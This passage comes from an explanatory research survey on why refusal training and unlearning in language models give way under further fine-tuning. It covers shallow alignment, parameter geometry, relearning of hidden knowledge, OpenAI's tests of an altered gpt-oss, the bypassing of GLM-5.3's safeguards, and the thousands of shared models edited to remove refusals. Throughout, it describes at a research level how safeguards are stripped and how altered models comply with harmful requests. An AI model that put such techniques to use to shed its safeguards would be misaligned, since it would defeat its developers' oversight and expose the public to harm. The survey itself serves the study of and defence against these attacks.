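Model size is not a simple explanation either. Larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, but Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered language models needed slightly fewer, with 0.13 million at the smallest size and 0.10 million at the largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Their larger models were also pretrained for longer, while the protein models all had the same amount of pretraining, so the shares for the two sets of models are not directly comparable.

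A test on a DNA model supports the protein study's finding. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Black, Hanke, Maiwald and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, this partially restored the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so the fraction restored is unknown. Aaron Maiwald worked on both this test and the protein study.

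### Costs and blurred boundaries

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. But a developer must decide what to remove before pretraining, and changing that decision can mean training another model. O'Brien's team had a $476,000 computing contract for its pretraining runs, even though its models are small by current standards. Roland and colleagues calculate that serving five groups of users, each permitted different subjects, would take five filtered models and five times the training. They propose a single model with removable parts, which closely matched filtering in their tests.

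Filters also depend on good labels. When Roland's team labelled only half of the training data, the filtered model was as good at the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt.

Because subjects overlap, filtering one out of the training data can also weaken a model on another. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine made the models worse at predicting correct answers to medical questions, as intended, but it also did about a third as much damage on biology questions. A narrower filter would preserve more biology but also leave in more medicine. Barez and colleagues warn that models that have undergone unlearning may rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless facts, and filtered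 models may do the same.

### Why filtering does not make refusals last

O'Brien's team also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another group, one on ordinary data and one on data with toxic and harmful text removed. After fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant than versions of the ordinary one. The filtered models were also much easier to mislead with examples of compliance in the prompt.

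*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as complying with requests. A model can learn to comply with a harmful request from a few examples, even if it lacks the knowledge to give a useful answer. This explanation fits the experiments on harmful fine-tuning, where ten examples were often enough, but two small models are limited evidence for it.

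Filtering can also affect how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford did not test whether these refusals would survive further fine-tuning.

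## Theory and measurements inside the model

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a little further training undoes refusals and unlearning. Most rest on measurements inside the model, such as how far its parameters moved or which activations changed. These measurements show what changes when refusals fail or knowledge returns, but not whether that change is the cause. Only some of the studies tested this by blocking the change and checking whether the same thing still happens.

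### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment. If h is a harmful answer to request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

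P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Refusal training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, the probability of the harmful answer's first word. If the model does produce that word, it is then as likely to finish the answer as it was before the training.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the 330 test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Researchers made the base version of Llama-2, which has had no refusal training, start its answers with similar phrases. Its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look fairly safe when it has learned only to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. The researchers then compared the probabilities that the chat and base models assigned to each token in a fixed set of harmful answers. The two models differed greatly on the first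 few tokens and much less on later ones. A pair of Gemma models showed the same pattern.

If refusal depends on so few tokens, harmful fine-tuning should remove it within a few updates. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 experiment, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens also changed the most, but this is weak evidence, because any model that switches from refusing to complying must change its opening words, whatever the cause.

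As a better test, the team blocked the change by adding a penalty to fine-tuning that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and left later tokens much freer. After training on the harmful examples, Llama's rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and Gemma's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. The models still learned harmless tasks, though Llama solved 37.4% of mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the first few tokens is therefore enough to preserve refusals. But a model with much deeper refusal training would also keep refusing if its first five tokens stayed the same, so the result doesn't prove that refusals are fragile because they are shallow.

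The same team also made the refusals deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they forced the model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. It also lost less of its safety after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe, so shallow refusals cannot fully explain why further training undoes safety.

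Later measurements by other groups show that how far the effects of refusal training extend into a response depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each token position in three models. Teaching the examples in stages raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training a model to assess a request before answering it. The changes from that training were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

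Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also find that ordinary safety training changes early tokens much more than later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this mathematically from a model's tendency to continue what it has begun. Once a refusal has started, even the base model will probably finish it, so there is little left to learn from the later tokens. The experiment with refusal phrases fits this explanation well.

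Work by several groups supports the description of refusal training as shallow, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, limits this conclusion to selected models and settings. The evidence that shallowness is what makes fine-tuning so damaging comes mostly from the original team's experiments.

### A small part of the parameters

Refusals may also depend on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), the usual source for this idea, reported that altering a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect. Three of the researchers, including Xiangyu Qi and Peter Henderson, also worked on the shallow-alignment paper. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites supporting evidence from two other groups. One traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention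 heads, the components that move information between tokens, and the other attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons.

This raises a puzzle. A model has billions of parameters, so an update for an unrelated task should almost entirely miss a few sensitive directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training misses them at first and then bends towards them, because the direction that best improves the new task keeps changing as the parameters move. In its simplest form, their result for early training is

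movement in sensitive directions ≈ γt²

damage to safety ≈ λ · (γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

where t is the amount of training, γ is how strongly the new task bends the path towards the sensitive directions, and λ is how sharply safety falls along them. Doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable", but the claim holds only under four assumptions. The original model must be optimal at the safe behaviour, sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, training must start almost at right angles to those directions, and γ must not be close to zero. They did not measure γ because calculating it takes too much computation for large models.

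Their experiments instead confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and tested an "overlap score", which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the parameters along those directions. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven data sets. When they trained all parameters, the score generally separated the damaging data sets from the safer ones, but it failed for the 100 Alpaca examples chosen to be damaging. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm. Because the score uses the fine-tuned model's parameters, a developer can calculate it only after training, though before testing the model's answers.

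Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the sensitive directions affect only safety. If they do, a developer could remove the part of a fine-tuning update that lies along them, which would remove the harmful behavior but keep the new skill. The team identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the parameters of five Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, and removed those directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and it fell faster than when the team removed random directions. In models with their developers' ordinary safety training, the changes from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with the changes from mathematics fine-tuning than with those from safety training.

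These findings contradict the idea of a separate safety region that a developer could isolate. They are consistent with the finding about 3% of the weights, because a weight can be essential to refusals and also useful for other things.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by the amount of data behind each behaviour. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end. Under the same force, the weaker spring stretches more, and in a language model the behaviour learned from less data gives way more. They call this elasticity. Their theorem says roughly that when a small amount of new data disturbs the model,

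(loss of fit to safety data) / (loss of fit to pretraining data) ∝ (size of pretraining data) / (size of safety data)

If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as fast.

The theorem treats the model as an ideal compressor of its training data. It assumes that answers follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common and most rare. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theorem's main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on the pretraining, safety and new data together. In real fine-tuning, the model trains on the new data last and alone, so the theorem does not apply directly.

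One prediction is that moving a model back towards its earlier state is easier than moving it forwards. The team fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Going back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions use different training texts, so the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

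A more surprising prediction is that models with more safety training should fall further when someone reverses it. The team trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started out safer but ended up less safe. The same happened when the team replaced safe and unsafe answers with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had more pretraining. Bowen's team also found that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average.

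These tests scored how safe or positive the answers were, not how close the model had come to its pretrained state, so a model that was only learning from the unsafe examples would score much the same. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with harmless data, where the Llama model with more extra refusal training ended up safer. Ji's team trained on data that directly opposed the earlier training, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the prediction doesn't carry over to benign fine-tuning.

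### Two goals that pull on the same parameters

A simpler possibility is that the changes that improve performance on the new task also make harmful answers more likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* while training Llama-2 on Alpaca. As the model learned the harmless data, its loss on harmful answers fell too. They also compared the direction that best improves the task with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely. The cosine similarity between the two (0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical ones) was above 0.3 in many layers throughout training.

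Wu and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis. Some similarity is to be expected, since Alpaca's answers and harmful answers both do what the user asked, unlike refusals. Guo's team also found considerable damage from low-conflict examples, though their test was incomplete.

The measured similarity is hard to reconcile with the assumption in Springer's theory that training starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. The two teams defined their directions differently, so the measurement does not strictly contradict the assumption. Springer and colleagues also allow for training that overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start. In that case, the damage begins immediately and grows with the square of training time, and their fourth-power law is not needed to explain it.

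Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, put limits on what a developer can lose when trying to preserve safety. Suppose the developer keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the original model. Then

safety loss after ≤ safety loss before + L · ε

where L is the fastest rate at which safety loss can change within that distance. The assumption, called local Lipschitz continuity, is that safety loss has no sudden jumps there. A smaller ε protects safety better but leaves the model less room to learn.

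A developer can instead mix safety examples into the training and give them weight λ. A larger λ lowers the limit on safety loss, which also depends on how closely the added examples resemble the original safety data. The cost to the new task is

extra task loss ≤ λ · Σ p(x) · D(x)

where the sum covers only prompts x that occur in both data sets, p(x) is how common the prompt is among the safety examples, and D(x) is how much the two sets disagree about the answer. This result assumes that log-probabilities are bounded, that the model can reproduce both sets of target answers exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution.

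Both formulas give upper limits, so they don't prove that a trade-off must occur. If the two data sets share no prompts, the second formula predicts no trade-off. Alssum's team did lose a little accuracy in mathematics when they replayed safety examples, although school mathematics and harmful requests have few prompts in common. This may be partly because their method also penalised changes in the model's outputs, but real training probably falls short of the theory's ideal too.

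Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B, using Orca, a set of general instructions, in place of safety data. As predicted, training on code-editing data, which overlaps little with Orca, reduced task performance less than training on Alpaca did. The experiment did not measure refusals.

### Recognising harm but complying anyway

A model that answers a harmful request after benign fine-tuning may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so and comply anyway. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct. They found one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. The two directions were almost at right angles in the middle layers, so a model's activations could change along one without changing along the other.

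After benign fine-tuning, the model's activations on harmful requests moved slightly towards the harmless side but much further towards compliance. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate. Guo's account, in which fine-tuning disturbs the step from recognition to refusal, predicts this pattern. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as it continues a harmful answer, so recognition seems to persist even while the model complies.

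The activations cited as evidence for recognition may partly reflect differences in topic or style, because Zhang and colleagues defined their directions using harmful requests from one data set and harmless ones from Alpaca. Even if the activations do contain information about harm, the model may not use it.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping directions. They compared the directions in which each group of activations varies most. Two groups can vary in the same directions and still lie far apart, so this result and the finding that the groups are separated can both be right.

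### Drift towards harmful models

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the parameters during training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first fine-tuned copies of a model on harmful answers and took the change in parameters as the "danger" direction. They found a "safety" direction by training another copy to prefer safe answers. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly.

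The parameters moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Early in training, movement along the danger direction rose from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The model seems to have crossed a threshold, whereas in Springer's theory, movement speeds up as safety collapses. However, the danger direction may not match Springer's sensitive directions.

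The team used the same idea to score single training examples. For each one, they calculate the update it would cause and take

risk = similarity to the danger direction − similarity to the safety direction

summed over the parts of the network that training changes. They report that the score identified damaging examples across three models and two data sets, and that it carried over to other model sizes and from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

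Even if the score predicts damage, it may not identify the cause. Dolly and the harmful data both train a model to imitate direct answers to instructions, while the safety direction comes from a different kind of training. Some of the movement towards "danger" could therefore be movement towards answering instructions in general. A third direction, made by training a model to imitate harmless answers, would have been a useful control.

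### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these accounts describe the same event at different levels. Training on ordinary instructions moves the parameters towards answering, the activations shift towards compliance, and the first words of the response change from an apology to an answer. A small set of sensitive weights could speed this up. All of this could happen while the model still recognises harm.

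Elasticity is compatible with all of these findings but is less firmly supported. It could explain why refusals give way before general ability does, but so could the idea that refusals depend on few weights. Elasticity also relies on the size of the pretraining data, which doesn't explain why 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones do far more damage than 100 random ones.

If safety is as entangled with general learning as Ponkshe's experiments indicate, it cannot occupy its own separable directions. Conflict between the new task and safety cannot be necessary for the damage if Guo's low-conflict examples really had no conflict, but it is uncertain whether they had none.

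### Where unlearned knowledge goes

For unlearning, the main question is whether the knowledge is still in the model. Fast recovery is consistent with knowledge that was hidden rather than removed, especially when the retraining data don't contain the answers. Models whose original training data were filtered to exclude the knowledge don't show the same recovery when trained on harmless text. Two groups have tried to find out how unlearning hides knowledge.

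*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* analyses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set. A few dominant components, the directions in which activations vary most, account for most of the variation, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Retraining then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, and reversed changes in the minor components much less. A simplified theory gives

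share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of a component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 95%, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 3%. The theory treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining data share the dominant components of the forget set.

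If the explanation is right, unlearning that targets minor components should last longer. The researchers tested this with Deeb and Roger's method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. They combined minor-component targeting with two unlearning methods, RMU and MLP Breaking, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the training updates.

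| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

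Targeting minor components lowered the final score by only 0.7 points with RMU and 3.8 with MLP Breaking, but it helped more when combined with CIR. CIR also steers training away from dominant components, so the results support the general idea. However, the new method's weak effect on its own suggests that the theory is incomplete.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured each neuron's influence on an answer the model had been trained to forget. They multiplied the neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the answer's probability. Neurons with a positive result support the answer, and those with a negative result suppress it. If unlearning erased a fact, the supporting influence should shrink. In models unlearned with common methods, suppression grew more than support shrank, so the methods seemed to hide the facts more than remove them.

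The team then added a penalty for new suppression to gradient difference, a common unlearning method. They unlearned facts about celebrities in two 3-billion-parameter models, retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts, and tested them on the rest. With the penalty, accuracy on those facts was 14.8% for Llama-3.2 and 4.8% for Qwen-2.5, compared with 48.1% and 27.8% without it. After training on 1,000 harmless Alpaca examples, Llama-3.2 reached 13.3% with the penalty and 33.3% without it. Penalising suppression thus made the unlearning more resistant to further training. This is stronger evidence than the influence scores alone, but the penalty could also have helped by changing how far or in what direction the parameters moved. NPO, which has no such penalty, did almost as well on Llama-3.2 after retraining on forgotten facts, at 18.3%.

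The two explanations are compatible, because new suppressing neurons could act mainly along the dominant components, where retraining most easily reverses their effect. If so, knowledge from pretraining would return as soon as the suppression weakened, without the model relearning it.

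## Developers' own tests and released models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that other people could do the same once they had the parameters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

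Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the version the developer publishes. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access after a release. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

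OpenAI tested whether an altered gpt-oss would reach "High" capability, a level defined in its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model at this level gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond the help already available. The team assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This adversary is far stronger than the one in Qi's experiment with ten harmful examples.

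### Removing refusals and adding capability

The team trained the model further in two ways. The first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. The second was meant to make it more skilled in biology and cybersecurity. The team trained it on specialist biology data and had it practise searching the web for biology and solving 264 hacking exercises for cybersecurity.

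In the Safety Gap Toolkit's formula, removing refusals raises the share of dangerous questions the model answers, and adding capability raises accuracy. Removing refusals takes few resources, but it only exposes what the model can already do. Adding capability takes data, expertise and computing power, and it may achieve little if the developer has already trained the model thoroughly.

One of the biology tests requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After the further training, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing.

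A developer that runs this kind of test assumes that refusal training can be removed, so its decision to release the model depends on how much harm the model could do without refusals. Refusal training still affects everyone who uses the unaltered model, but it can't make up for a dangerous level of capability. If the altered gpt-oss had reached High, training the original to refuse more reliably would not have changed that result.

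### Results in biology

The team mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had kept o3 closed and judged it to be below its High capability threshold. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also be below High.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | Higher | Lower |
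| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The 80% expert score for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, so it is a different measure from some of the other expert scores. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model did better. The one-point lead over o3 on this test is also fragile, because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and o3 is ahead in the model card, which uses the final version.

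SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with the team, and the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. The model did score below o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests as a group, but "no better than o3" is a safer summary of all the evidence.

The team also compared the altered gpt-oss with three already public open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, but often only slightly. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. The other three models had not received the same further training or web access, and could score higher if they did. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what was already available.

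Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning could allow a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, to eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter.

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data, removing hazardous biology and roughly halving several other biology data sets. The study found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The result is weak evidence against the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because the comparison mainly tests the halving, and a model can learn a subject from half the documents.

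### Results in cybersecurity

Further training helped much less in cybersecurity. The altered model improved slightly on professional-level hacking exercises that the team had kept out of the training data, but the gain was within the margin of error. In the model card, its score is 3 percentage points below o3's. The team also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes a long sequence of steps, and no model completed any of them unaided.

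The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so further training had no refusals to remove. Web access hardly helped either. The model chose not to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early.

Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live system would risk discovery.

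### What outsiders could check

OpenAI has an interest in finding its own model safe to release, and a weak attempt to make the model dangerous would produce that result. The team used the company's most effective reinforcement learning methods, which is evidence that the attempt was serious. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better tools around the model might have raised its scores. They also note that an adversary could do something they did not try, which is to pretrain the model further on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

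OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11. METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations and that OpenAI adopted nine of those. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations fully implemented.

The sixth asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the altered model was, or whether it would have counted as High under a slightly stricter rule.

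METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. It considered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days and did not judge whether releasing the model was wise.

This was a review of the method, so it doesn't count as a replication. Because gpt-oss is public, other researchers can attempt a conceptual replication by training it for the same purpose. A direct replication would need OpenAI's internal training system and data.

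### What other developers published

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model. The reports for the other nine did not mention such tests:

- Qwen3 (Alibaba)
- DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek)
- Gemma 3 (Google)
- Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA)
- Granite 3.3 (IBM)
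- Phi-4 (Microsoft)
- EXAONE-Deep (LG AI Research)
- LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML)
- GLM-4.5 (Z.ai)

None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues emphasise that a developer may have run tests without publishing them. They chose the models in October 2025, so their survey doesn't show whether practice has changed since.

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-4.5, took more visible precautions with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, the company published the model's scores on two cybersecurity tests and held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had also trained it to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads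 the parameters can leave out the screening and monitoring.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor, then tested the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, a contrast in which the company has a commercial interest. The figures cover ways around the safeguards in general, so they are not comparable with harmful-response rates after fine-tuning. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the news outlet *Transformer* that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

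The case for releasing gpt-oss was that even an altered version would not be capable enough to cause severe harm. That case is harder to make for GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could build complete software exploits on its own. In one of their tests, it produced a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts. Z.ai instead defends the release by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools for defence.

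### Altered models in circulation

People also remove refusals outside the laboratory and share the resulting models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that in May 2026 a large model-sharing platform listed over 6,000 models whose parameters had been edited directly to remove refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024.

Two other counts use broader search terms. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models without safeguards in November 2025, and Stokel-Walker found more than 6,500 in July 2026. The two searches used different labels, so their figures don't establish a decline. Only the NPR figures cover the same kind of model over time, and they rose tenfold.

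All of these counts depend on how uploaders describe their models. Uploaders may exaggerate or post several versions of the same model. One uploader claims that an altered model refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, but the figure comes from the uploader's own tests.

The counts are also limited evidence about fine-tuning. Directly edited models outnumber those altered by other methods on the platform, according to research that NPR cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Most academic experiments on removing refusals have used fine-tuning, while people who share altered models seem to prefer direct editing, which needs no training examples. The counts support the general claim that refusals are easy to remove, but they do not replicate the fine-tuning experiments.

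They do show that people alter current models, whereas most of the published experiments used small or older ones. By early October 2026, altered versions of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, were already circulating. That month the platform took down one version that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models remained, and the platform did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one. Its rules forbid models designed to break into systems, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for that.

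### Use, harm and accidental damage

A Reuters story from January 2026 gives some evidence that people use uploaded models, which an upload alone does not show. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' security controls, with safeguards removed in hundreds of cases. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys carried out the research over 293 days, according to Aaj TV's version of the story. Studies of servers will miss many users, because a model on a private computer can run without an internet connection.

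The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim may be a boast, and it doesn't show whether the model's answers were correct or included anything the person couldn't have found with a web search. Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Security researchers work with them, and police can use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

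Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told *Transformer* that ready-made altered models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing altered models to everyone. How much this difference matters depends on how many people would misuse an altered model but could not make one, which upload counts don't measure.

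The counts are even less informative about how often fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. People who remove refusals on purpose often say so publicly, which is how researchers find their models. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service has no reason to label it unsafe. It may never notice the change, and it may keep the model private.
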